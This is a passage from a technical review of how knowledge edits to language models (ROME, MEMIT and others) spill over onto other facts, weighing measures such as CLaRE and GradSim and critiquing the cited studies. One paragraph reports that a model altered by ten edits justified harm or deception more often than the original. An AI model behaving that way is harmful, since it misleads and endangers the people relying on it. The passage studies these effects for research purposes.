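The toy setting may also help explain why facts about other subjects stayed almost entirely intact. Each name is a single token, so an edit can't spread through a shared word ending, as it could between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

### Signs of a vulnerable fact

Takahashi and colleagues also looked for properties that distinguish the most disruptive edits, including the subject's degree, which is the number of links it has in the graph. The Spearman correlation between degree and the model's loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94 in the hub models and between 0.26 and 0.33 in the random-graph models. (Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely.) The researchers describe the weaker correlation as not significant, although the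 p-values they report for it are 0.0002 or lower.

Part of the link with degree may arise only because there are more facts to break about high-degree entities. If every edit breaks half of the facts about its subject, an edit to a hub with 40 facts breaks 20, and an edit to an entity with 4 facts breaks 2. If accuracy is measured over the whole graph, the loss will then grow with degree, even though facts about hubs are no more fragile than other facts.

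Another possible predictor was how far the edit moves the subject's hidden state at the edited layer. With ROME, this distance is essentially the length of the value change, which ROME computes before changing any weights, so it could be used to predict the loss of accuracy in advance. Its correlation with that loss was about 0.3 in the random-graph models and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two shallower hub models. In the 24-layer hub model it was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

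Predicting which facts about the edited subject will change is a separate problem. Takahashi and colleagues compared affected and unaffected facts on three measures and tested each difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If affected and unaffected facts were equally common, the best single cut-off on a measure would correctly classify a fraction (1 + statistic) / 2 of them, compared with half by guessing.

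In all six models, affected facts had relations more similar, on average, to the edited fact's relation than unaffected facts did. In the 6-layer random-graph model, for example, the average similarity between the relation vectors was 0.59 for affected facts and 0.49 for unaffected facts. But the distributions overlapped heavily. The statistic measuring their separation ranged from 0.09 to 0.34, so the best similarity cut-off would correctly classify between 55 and 67 per cent of facts as affected or unaffected.

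The result for object density is weaker. This measure is high when a fact's final hidden state has close neighbours, and the idea is that a small change there can turn one answer into another. Affected facts had a clearly higher average density only in the 24-layer hub model, at 0.477 against 0.402. Their average was higher by no more than 0.01 in four other models, and it was lower in the 6-layer random-graph model, at 0.367 against 0.382. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless write that affected facts had consistently higher density.

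Their third measure, knowledge distortion, separated the groups best overall, with statistics between 0.25 and 0.40. It divides the change in a fact's final hidden state by the change in the subject's state at the edited layer. Both changes can be measured only after the edit, so the measure can't forecast side effects. It is also close to the side effect itself, because facts about the same subject have the same denominator and differ in distortion only by how far their final states moved.

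### A first-order rule

Calculus gives a more general way to estimate how much a fact changes. Let f_y(θ) be the score that a model with weights θ gives to an answer, such as the log-probability of "Paris" as the location of the Louvre. An edit adds Δ to the weights. If Δ is small, then

f_y(θ + Δ) − f_y(θ) ≈ ∇f_y · Δ

The gradient ∇f_y gives the rate at which the score rises as each weight increases. The rule multiplies each rate by the change in that weight and adds up the results. Its error grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so it works best for small edits.

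Suppose the edit is a single step of gradient ascent on f_x, the score of the new answer to the edited question. Then Δ = η∇f_x, where η is the step size. Applying the rule to both facts and dividing one change by the other gives

change in f_y / change in f_x ≈ (‖∇f_y‖ / ‖∇f_x‖) cos(∇f_x, ∇f_y)

The cosine between two facts' gradients determines whether editing one raises or lowers the probability of the other. The size of the change also depends on how sensitive the other fact is, measured by the length of its gradient. For example, a step might raise the log-probability of "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower by 3. If the Louvre's gradient is equally long and the cosine is −0.2, the log-probability of "Paris" for the Louvre falls by 0.6, and its probability drops to 55 per cent of what it was. If the Louvre's gradient is twice as long, the log-probability falls by 1.2 and the probability drops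 to 30 per cent of what it was.

ROME doesn't take a gradient step, but the rule still applies to its update. Let kₜ be the key at token t of the other prompt, and let uₜ be the gradient of f_y with respect to the edited layer's output at that token. The gradient with respect to the edited matrix W is then the sum of the products uₜkₜᵀ. Taking its inner product with ROME's update gives

change in f_y ≈ Σₜ α(kₜ) uₜ · (v* − Wk*)

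Each token contributes its spillover coefficient multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to the value change. Two facts can therefore overlap completely at the edited layer and still be affected differently. If the score for the Eiffel Tower's architect is insensitive to movement in the direction of the value change, the rule predicts that the score won't change, even with a coefficient of 1.

By the same algebra, if each fact depends on W through only one token, the cosine between two facts' gradients with respect to W is the cosine between their keys multiplied by the cosine between their u vectors. Two facts with nearly identical keys can therefore have nearly orthogonal gradients if their u vectors are nearly orthogonal.

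### Gradient similarity

The best-known test of this idea is *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* by Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They defined GradSim as the cosine between two facts' gradients with respect to the model's weights, using the answers the model gives before the edit. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on questions from RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. GradSim correlated with how far the edit spread across models, editing methods and measures of success, with a Pearson correlation as high as 0.85.

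The 0.85 figure comes from questions whose answers ought to change as a logical consequence of the edit. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should then give Arabic as his language. RippleEdits also has two tasks in which the answer ought to stay the same, and on these Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is relevant where change is expected, but it is a negative result for forecasting side effects.

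Under the first-order rule, we would expect some correlation there. In a model with only two candidate answers, raising the probability of "Rome" is the same as lowering that of "Paris". A fact whose gradient resembles that of the old answer should therefore lose probability, and a closer resemblance should mean a larger loss. GradSim may hide this pattern because it ignores the lengths of the gradients and covers weights throughout the model. ROME changes only one matrix and MEMIT a few, so much of the similarity GradSim measures is in weights that the edit doesn't touch. These editors also make changes large enough to replace an answer, which may be too large for a rule that assumes small ones.

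Two further experiments show that statements' similarity in gradients does not always match their similarity in meaning. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The likelihoods of the edited and negated statements rose almost in proportion, and their gradients were very similar. When Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other, the edit rarely carried over. The gradients of the two versions had a cosine similarity near zero, even though both versions state the same fact.

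### Similarity of hidden states

A newer method dispenses with gradients. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement), which scores a pair of facts by the cosine between two hidden states of the unedited model:

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The method uses the hidden state at the last token of the subject, taken from the deepest layer that causal tracing associates with stored facts. That is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, the model has to run only up to that layer. For Llama 3, the method stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim would store a 32-gigabyte gradient. This makes it practical to compare every pair in the study's collection of 11,427 facts.

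To test the scores, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of the three models, with one fact to edit and one control fact that should stay the same. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, and PRUNE, the last two of which limit how far an edit moves the weights. They then measured the disturbance to the control fact by the logit shift, which is the distance between the model's full vectors of output scores before and after the edit, and by the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer.

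Across the fifteen combinations of model and editor, CLaRE's ranking of the pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with the logit shift and 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in log-probability. On the same pairs, GradSim reached 0.39 to 0.69 for the logit shift and 0.31 to 0.60 for the change in log-probability. CLaRE did better in every combination, and its advantage was largest on Llama 3.

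Control facts hardly changed below a cosine similarity of about 0.7, but the disturbance rose steeply above it. Most pairs in the collection have a cosine between 0.2 and 0.6, so by this rule most edits should hardly affect most facts. That agrees with the spillover coefficients Hu and colleagues measured, which were mostly near zero with a few large exceptions. Baser and colleagues hypothesize that 0.7 marks a geometric boundary because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

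### How far to trust the correlations

These are the strongest published correlations between activation geometry and the size of side effects, but they come from a selected sample. Baser and colleagues first made trial edits with AlphaEdit, then picked the 1,000 pairs to cover a broad range of logit shifts. A random sample would have consisted mostly of pairs with low similarity and little change, leaving hardly any differences to rank.

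Selecting pairs by their outcome tends to raise a correlation. For a straight-line relation with even scatter, a correlation of 0.5 across all pairs becomes 0.87 in a sample whose outcomes vary three times as widely. Baser and colleagues don't report the correlation for randomly chosen pairs, so the inflation here is unknown. The comparison with GradSim is more reliable than the absolute values, because both methods ranked the same selected pairs.

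The results for Llama 3 also vary within the paper. In a second experiment, Baser and colleagues computed the correlation with the logit shift separately for every layer, using what they describe as the same pairs, models and editors. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the values at the chosen layer are within about 0.12 of those in the main comparison. For Llama 3, most are more than 0.2 lower:

| Editor, on Llama 3 8B | CLaRE, main comparison | CLaRE, layer-by-layer analysis | GradSim |
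|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| MEMIT | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| PRUNE | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| RECT | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ROME | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Baser and colleagues don't comment on the difference, and the choice of layer can't explain it, because no layer of Llama 3 exceeds 0.71 in the layer-by-layer analysis. CLaRE does much better than GradSim even on the lower figures, but 0.62 to 0.71 is the more cautious estimate for the largest and most recent of the three models.

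Baser and colleagues don't report how many of the pairs share a subject, which matters because any two prompts that start with "Ernest Hemingway" have the same hidden state at the name. Their cosine is therefore 1, and an edit to one passes its full value change to the other. A sample that mixed such pairs with unrelated ones would show a high correlation even if CLaRE did no better than the rule that only facts about the same subject change. The correlation among pairs with different subjects would show whether CLaRE does better than that rule.

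Some evidence suggests that CLaRE's high scores reflect more than shared subjects. In one GPT-J cluster of 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, 87.9 per cent of the links with a cosine above 0.7 join facts about different subjects. But these links only measure similarity. The paper lists Kate Winslet's citizenship as a fact that "affects 1257 facts" in GPT-J, or 11 per cent of the collection. That is the number of facts above the 0.7 threshold, and Baser and colleagues didn't edit her citizenship and check all of them for damage. The facts with the most links also differ greatly between models, so a map of risky facts made for one model is a poor guide to another. In GPT-J, film and pop stars have the most links. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, most of the leading facts concern countries, and the highest counts are only 296 and 89.

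Shared wording may explain some of the high scores. The prompts "The official language of Germany is" and "The official language of Poland is" have the same words before the country, so the hidden states at "Germany" and "Poland" have the same context. Their cosine similarity in Llama 3 is 0.84. Paraphrases strongly changed the keys in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, so a useful test would be to reword one of the two prompts and measure how far the score falls.

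Both measures of disturbance also leave out information. The absolute change in log-probability doesn't distinguish a gain in confidence from a loss. The logit shift can be large even when the model's predictions haven't changed, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, such as GPT-2 XL, adding 0.1 to each logit produces a shift of 22. Neither measure records which answer is most probable after the edit, so a high correlation doesn't show that CLaRE can predict which answers will change or what they will change to.

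Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk and give six examples of similar pairs with little disturbance. After they changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital moved by only 0.07, although the two facts have a cosine of 0.88. In the other five examples, which also count as small changes in this experiment, the log-probabilities moved by between 1.03 and 2.12. If the logarithms are natural, the probability of the original answer changed by a factor of about 3 to 8.

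The result is correlational, as Baser and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't check whether the same control facts would also have moved under a random weight change of the same size, or after an edit to an unrelated fact. They also didn't compare CLaRE with the spillover coefficient, which is just as easy to compute before an edit and, for ROME, gives the exact effect at the edited layer. Unlike spillover, CLaRE uses no whitening and gives the same score in both directions. If CLaRE still predicted the final disturbance better, that would suggest that the similarity of hidden states matters for how later layers process a change.

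### Closeness among facts about one subject

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, looked more closely at the facts that edits damage most. For each edit from RippleEdits, they assembled one group of facts that should change with it and another group, about the same subject as the edit, that should stay the same. If the edit replaces the president of the United States, the first lady should change, while the capital, currency, language and continent should not.

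They applied each edit to GPT-J with five editors: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, which refines MEMIT's target values, and GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to carry an edit to related facts. On average, 64.7 per cent of the preserved facts went from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate among facts GPT-J answered correctly before the edit must be at least this high, because the denominator also includes facts it already got wrong. This is consistent with the toy models, in which 43 to 83 per cent of the other facts about the edited subject changed.

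AlphaEdit had the highest rate of the five, at 71.2 per cent, even though it is designed to protect existing knowledge. Its projection can't protect a fact whose key is nearly the same as the edited one, because any update that changes the output for one key will also change it for the other. GLAME had the lowest rate, at 54.5 per cent, so the choice of editor makes some difference, but none of the five came close to leaving the subject's other facts intact.

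Huang and colleagues then examined which edits did the most damage, using three measures from the unedited model. Key proximity is the average cosine similarity between the edited fact's key and its neighbours' keys. Gradient similarity is calculated as in GradSim, but only for the edited layer. Density is high when the keys of the preserved facts lie close together. They split the edits into three equal groups by each measure and compared the groups' average outcomes.

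An edit disturbed more of the preserved neighbouring facts when their keys were closer to its own, as expected from the spillover coefficient. Density gave the clearest signal, with more damage when the preserved keys clustered more tightly. This makes sense if the preserved facts share a subject, because their keys can then differ only through the words around its name. A tight cluster means that those words barely change the key, so the edited layer receives almost the same input for the capital of the United States as for its currency. Takahashi and colleagues measured the density of final hidden states, which are close to the answer, and this difference may be why their measure was a much weaker signal.

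Gradient similarity was only weakly linked to the damage, although for most editors higher similarity went with better spread to the facts that should change. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern. In tests by Baser and colleagues, GradSim's correlations with side effects reached 0.69, but those pairs came from the whole collection and were chosen to cover a wide range of disturbances. Gradient similarity may be good enough to tell related facts from unrelated ones, but not to rank facts about the same subject. Baser and colleagues also recorded only how far a log-probability moved, whereas Qin and colleagues recorded whether it rose or fell.

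Among facts that should change, edits spread better to those with moderate key proximity than to those with low proximity, but the group with the highest proximity could do worse again. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to neighbours that need different new answers. If an edit moves a footballer to another club, his league and his coach should both change, but to different things. When the keys for these two facts nearly coincide, a single update pushes both values in the same direction and can't easily give each its own answer, so the edit can reach both facts without making them correct.

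All three measures are taken before the edit, so they can be used as forecasts, unlike the distortion measure in the toy models. However, each sorts whole edits into three groups and doesn't identify individual facts. Huang and colleagues call the patterns correlational and don't separate them from the effects of other properties of the facts, such as how strongly the model predicted each answer. They also built the neighbourhoods automatically from rules and language-model prompts, so some facts will be misclassified.

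### Damage and distance in meaning

The measures of closeness so far rely on the model's activations. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate text-embedding model to measure distance in meaning. It studies unlearning, a family of methods that remove knowledge of a topic instead of replacing one fact. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues started from 584 topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For each topic, they used the embedding model to find the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles, and a language model wrote questions about each article. The benchmark has 352,961 questions at graded distances from the unlearned topics.

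The original Llama 3 8B Instruct was about equally accurate at every distance from the target. Eight unlearned versions, each made with a different method, all lost the most accuracy near the target, and for nearly all of them the loss shrank as the articles became less related. Some loss near the target is intended, because a method that removes knowledge of anthrax should also remove knowledge of how to weaponise it. The losses further out, on subjects with little connection to biological weapons, are side effects in the same sense as in knowledge editing.

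The shape of the decline depended strongly on the method. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the topic, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, and GradDiff, which raises the model's error on the unwanted data, the drop was steep and persisted at all distances. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on three other models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and obtained nearly identical curves. They report the same for RMU, which misdirects the model's internal representations, but describe running it on only one of those additional models. The method therefore seems to affect the reach of the damage more than the choice of model does.

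Distance is only a rough measure of how related two topics are. "Agent Orange" is both a herbicide and a punk band, and the article ranked nearest to it is about an album with that title. Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two articles was closer to a topic. The workers agreed with the ranking in 85 to 97 per cent of cases when one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, but only about half the time when both were far away. The curves also average thousands of questions at each distance, so although they show that accuracy falls more on near topics than on far ones, they can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

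Even close to the target, nearness in meaning did not reliably predict how strongly a fact was affected. The models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the most closely related articles. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the concepts behind them. The gap was smaller when they plotted accuracy against the cosine between article embeddings instead of the rank, so part of it comes from how they measured distance.

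## What the affected answers change into

The spillover coefficient and CLaRE estimate how strongly an edit disturbs another fact, but neither predicts the new answer. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and the model then changes its answer about which river the Louvre stands on. It might copy the edit's new object and answer "Rome", even though the question asks for a river. It might make the same semantic shift as the edit and replace the Seine with its Roman counterpart, the Tiber. Or it might make an unrelated error and name the Danube.

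A question about the Louvre's location can't distinguish copying from a semantic step, because both predict "Rome". All of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts have this problem, since their subjects share the edited fact's old object. Copying and a semantic step predict different answers only when the old answer was something other than Paris.

### Copying from elsewhere in the prompt

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) report an early example of copying. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". This looks like copying because adding the difference between Paris and Rome to the activation for Honolulu would be unlikely to produce "Rome".

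The example led them to build CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. After the tower's move, a prompt about the Louvre's location would begin by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the old object a higher probability than the new one on 76 per cent of the ordinary prompts, but on only 14 per cent of the CounterFact+ prompts. The unedited model's score also fell, from 78 to 52 per cent, so part of the drop is unrelated to editing. Language models tend to favour words that have just appeared in the prompt.

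The average probabilities show the edit's effect more clearly. On the CounterFact+ prompts, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old object 8 percentage points more probability than the new one. After ROME, the new object led by 38 points, so its probability must have averaged at least 38 per cent. The lead was 12 points in GPT-J, and 6 points in GPT-2 XL after MEMIT.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for this kind of copying in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. In their example, after an edit places the Eiffel Tower in New York, GPT-J tends to place the Pyramids there too. They tested ROME, MEMIT and PMET on 1,683 facts, and counted a failure whenever the model gave the edit's new object a higher probability than the right answer. When the edited statement preceded a question about another subject, GPT-J failed in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, depending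 on the editor, compared with 38 per cent for the unedited model. For questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as the tower's colour, it failed in 72 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for the unedited model. When the prompt didn't mention the edited subject, the failure rate stayed within about three percentage points of the unedited model's 18 per cent.

The proposed mechanism involves attention heads, which set how much information each token takes from earlier ones. ROME changes the hidden state at the end of "Eiffel Tower". Heads in the middle and upper layers then give that position too much weight, even when the question is about the Pyramids, and carry "New York" to the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift. Attention drift doesn't require any overlap between the keys for the Pyramids and the tower, so the Pyramids' own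 spillover coefficient would not predict it.

In one test of this idea, they ran the original GPT-J but replaced the attention outputs in six neighbouring layers with those of the edited model. This alone lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the whole edit. They also found that the new object's probability rose as the most affected heads attended more to the edited subject, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 on the two kinds of question.

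The strongest evidence comes from the reverse intervention. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model cut the new object's probability by 54 per cent on one kind of question and 90 per cent on the other. Attention drift is therefore a cause of the copying. It may not be the only cause, because restoring the weights changes how much an attention head reads from the tower's name but leaves the edited state there unchanged.

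### Copying among facts about the edited subject

A question about the edited subject always contains its name, so copying can occur without any added sentence. Qin and colleagues call one form of this copying an over-ripple error. After they changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from America to Syria, the model answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The right answer is Arabic, and shifting "English" in the same semantic direction as America to Syria would also give "Arabic". "Syria" is the wrong type of answer, which is a useful sign of copying. The gradient for answering "Syria" to the language question was also much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for answering "Arabic" was. Qin and colleagues don't report how often the error occurs.

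*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured such errors systematically. In its standard example, a model edited to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. The paper calls this pattern editing overfit and introduces a benchmark, EVOKE, to find which questions trigger it. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the edit's new object on questions where that object was the wrong answer. MEND is an editor that uses a second, trained network to compute the weight change.

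| Question, after the Microsoft edit | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject: when was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% | 12.1% | 37.5% |
| Same relation: who founded Amazon? | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 13.3% | 56.5% |
| Two steps: which college did Microsoft's founder attend? | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 42.5% |
| Edit stated first, then: who founded Amazon? | 4.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% | 36.3% | 77.4% |

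ROME and MEMIT copy the new object mainly into facts about the same subject, while fine-tuning also copies it into facts that share only the relation. This is consistent with how the methods work, since ROME and MEMIT act on the subject's key and fine-tuning fits the whole sentence. Where the new object is copied therefore depends on the editing method as well as on which facts lie close together.

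The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied EVOKE to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. After MEMIT edits, the new object was more likely than the right answer for 70 to 75 per cent of questions about the same subject, up from 2 to 6 per cent before editing. For questions that shared only the relation, the rate was 18 to 21 per cent, but it was already 10 to 16 per cent before editing.

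Both groups trace the problem to what the editor optimises. A model trained to answer "Steve Jobs" after "Microsoft was founded by" can fit that sentence equally well by learning a fact about Microsoft's founder or by learning to say "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up. Zhang and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of the edited fact made the copying worse, while adding other facts about the same subject reduced it. They also changed how ROME chooses its value, v*, so that the edited model behaves more like an unedited one that has just read the new fact in its prompt. This lowered the new object's probability on same-subject questions in GPT-J from 54.2 to 10.2 per cent.

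Lowering the learning rate may work better than adding Zhang's constraints. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value, v*, with an unusually high learning rate of 0.5, then shrink the result if it becomes too long. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors are still far longer than the ones the model normally produces. With a learning rate of 0.01, the vectors had normal lengths, and MEMIT beat the version with Zhang's constraints on every measure they compared in Llama. Much of the copying may therefore come from where the optimiser places v*, rather than from how the model organises its facts. A forecast based only on the unedited model's keys would not account for this.

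The way a question is asked also affects the answer. The EVOKE scores come from the probabilities of a direct continuation, which leaves the model no room to work out an answer. When Ye and colleagues asked the two-step questions as ordinary chat messages, the models often reasoned through the steps. A second language model rated how well each reply agreed with the edited fact. Replies averaged 55 to 66 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 3 to 6 for the unedited models. For ROME on Qwen3.5, 57 per cent of replies received the top mark and 24 per cent the lowest. An edit that looks like copying in the direct test can therefore still produce a sensible answer in conversation. However, the chat experiment included only questions whose answers ought to change, and none where the old answer should survive, such as when Microsoft was founded.

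### What two-object scores leave out

Like the CounterFact score, most of these failure rates compare only two candidate answers, so a failure doesn't mean that the model would say the new object. If the probability of "Rome" rises to 2 per cent while "Seine" falls to 1 per cent, the test counts a failure even if the model's answer is "Danube" at 40 per cent. None of the tests records the probability of "Tiber", the answer that a semantic step predicts. The tests can detect copying because they are designed to, but they can't show how common it is compared with the other two patterns.

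The average probabilities in the table are better evidence, because an average of 54 per cent means that no other answer can average more than 46 per cent. But the same average could come from a model that copies with near certainty half of the time or from one that slightly favours copying every time. The remaining probability is also hard to interpret. After the ROME edit, GPT-J gave the right answer to same-subject questions a probability of 1.8 per cent, which leaves 44 per cent for all other words, and those aren't necessarily errors. Before the edit the right answer had only 7.0 per cent, presumably because many such prompts have several acceptable continuations and GPT-J hadn't learned every fact.

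Copying was much less common in the 12-layer hub model trained by Takahashi and colleagues, where it can account for at most about a quarter of the changed answers about the edited subject. A rank-one edit therefore doesn't always cause copying. The results might differ from those in GPT-J because Takahashi and colleagues edited the first layer, or because their model knew only made-up facts.

Some changes don't fit neatly into any of the three patterns. In the GPT-2 Medium example, mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". This is neither an exact copy nor an unrelated error, and it can happen without the model replacing a French item with its Italian counterpart. A model scores each possible next word by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that word. If the vectors for "Rome" and "Vatican" are similar, any change that raises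 the score of one will also raise the score of the other.

To detect such changes, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was about 22 times as high on CounterFact+ as on the ordinary prompts. Because both models read the same prompt, a general preference for recent words can't by itself explain the rise. Like the other measures of disturbance, the divergence doesn't identify the new answer.

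### What an open-ended search finds

Another approach is to let the edited model write freely and look for patterns in the text. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method gives the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 responses from each and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then uses the hypothesis to judge which of the two models wrote unseen texts. The method keeps a hypothesis only if these judgements beat chance by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

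They applied it to Llama 3 8B after ten successive ROME edits. The prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values, questions that invite common misconceptions, and the opening words of Wikipedia sentences. On average over three runs, 41 of 135 hypotheses passed for the first collection, 13 of 15 for the second and 37 of 50 for the third. The results of a conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality statements, shifted by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

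The clearest change was in subject matter. Given the opening words of sentences about actors, the original model mostly wrote about film and television careers, while the edited model often described the actors as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The edited model continued prompts about a baseball award and a poetry reading with passages about dissidents in Belarus and Tajikistan. It also answered personality prompts in the style of a psychological questionnaire, and justified harm or deception more often than the original did.

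Two of the ten edits had new objects from the same part of the world. One gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died, and another gave Tajikistan for Mohammad Naseem. Pope and colleagues take the drift as a sign that these edits spilled over. If they are right, the spillover reached prompts about quite different subjects, where attention to the edited name can't explain it. It also went beyond copying, since the answers included Belarus and Estonia, which appear in none of the ten edits. Like "Vatican" in the earlier example, both are related to the new objects.

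The evidence for that explanation is thin, though. Pope and colleagues examined all ten edits together, so they can't tell which edit caused which change, and some of the drift may come from the accumulated disturbance of ten updates. They suggest that the questionnaire style comes from the question format of the edits, but they didn't test this either. A hypothesis can also pass when only part of it is true, if that part helps identify the model.

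The number of findings also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three collections, about 29 hypotheses per run passed with the main judge, but only 14 and 17 with two alternative judges. The method doesn't find differences everywhere. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, no hypothesis about the personality prompts passed. A direct test of the Albanian drift would repeat the ten edits with Tirana and Tajikistan replaced by, for example, Lima and Bolivia. The new objects would be responsible if the edited model then turned actors into Andean politicians, but not if it still wrote about Soviet dissidents.

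## Whether side effects form analogy parallelograms

If a ROME edit changes the Eiffel Tower's country from France to Italy, the hidden state of any other input moves by α(k)δ at the edited layer, where α(k) is the input's spillover coefficient and δ = v* − Wk* is the edit's value change. According to the parallelogram hypothesis, the δ that leads from France to Italy also leads from Paris to Rome, so the edit would move other French answers towards their Italian counterparts.

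Parallel movement at the edited layer isn't evidence for the hypothesis. The algebra guarantees it for any rank-one update, even a random one. The hypothesis is about what the rest of the network does with the movement. Let o_q be the final hidden state from which the model reads its answer to question q. If the shift is small and only the landmark's name receives it, then

Δo_q ≈ α(k) J_q δ

Here J_q is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the final state changes with the hidden state at the edited layer. The hypothesis requires δ to be a clean semantic direction, so that J_q δ points from "France" to "Italy" for questions about a country and from "French" to "Italian" for questions about a language. It also requires later layers to respond linearly to δ, with much the same J_q for the Louvre as for the Fourvière basilica.

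Most spillover coefficients are far below 1, so most other facts move only a small part of the distance. The four points form a trapezium, with two parallel sides of unequal length. The hypothesis therefore predicts the direction an answer moves. The model may still keep its old answer while the counterpart becomes slightly more likely.

### Why the step may not be clean

ROME chooses v* to make the model give one answer to one question. It doesn't reward the right answer about the language spoken at the tower. If a vector n doesn't affect the country answer (J_country n = 0), then δ and δ + n insert the new country equally well, but n may change the language answer by any amount.

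A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model's preference for "Italy" over "France" rises with the first coordinate alone, while its preference for "Italian" over "French" rises by 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. Suppose also that the activations for Italian and French landmarks differ by (2, 1) on average.

| Value change δ | Gain of "Italy" over "France" | Gain of "Italian" over "French" |
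|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the average difference | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0), the shortest change | 2 | 1.2 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 |

All three changes make the edit succeed equally well. Suppose the model preferred "French" by a margin of 1.5 for some other landmark. If that landmark received the full change, only (2, 1) would switch its language to Italian. Plain gradient descent from the old value would reach (2, 0), because in a linear model it moves only along directions that affect the answer being trained. How much the language preference shifts then depends on how much the two questions rely on the same coordinates.

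Ye and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT write unusually long vectors, so real value changes may be further from a clean step. Over-ripple errors also suggest that part of δ raises the probability of the new object's word, whatever the question.

### An example that separates the explanations

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome and the model then also places the Louvre in Rome, the side effect fits copying and the parallelogram equally well. Both landmarks start in Paris, so the parallelogram's four corners reduce to two points and it also predicts Rome for the Louvre, since Paris + (Rome − Paris) = Rome.

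Editing one relation and asking about another can distinguish a parallelogram from copying or noise. For example, we can change a landmark's country from France to Italy, then ask the model for the landmark's city and language. The model should answer Rome and Italian if the side effects form a parallelogram, or Italy both times if it is copying the edited answer. Noise should produce neither pattern.

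For the edited landmark itself, however, "Italian" also follows logically from the edit, so a model could infer it without any parallelogram. A better test would use a landmark that the edit should have left alone, such as the Louvre.

Italy is also a problematic choice because the words "Italy" and "Italian" are closely related. A change that promotes one will tend to promote the other, and when the question is about language, the model may then answer "Italian" because "Italy" is the wrong type of answer. Italian is also a likely mistake even after an undirected disturbance, because it is similar to French. An edit from France to Egypt is more informative because Egypt's language isn't named after the country and isn't close to French.

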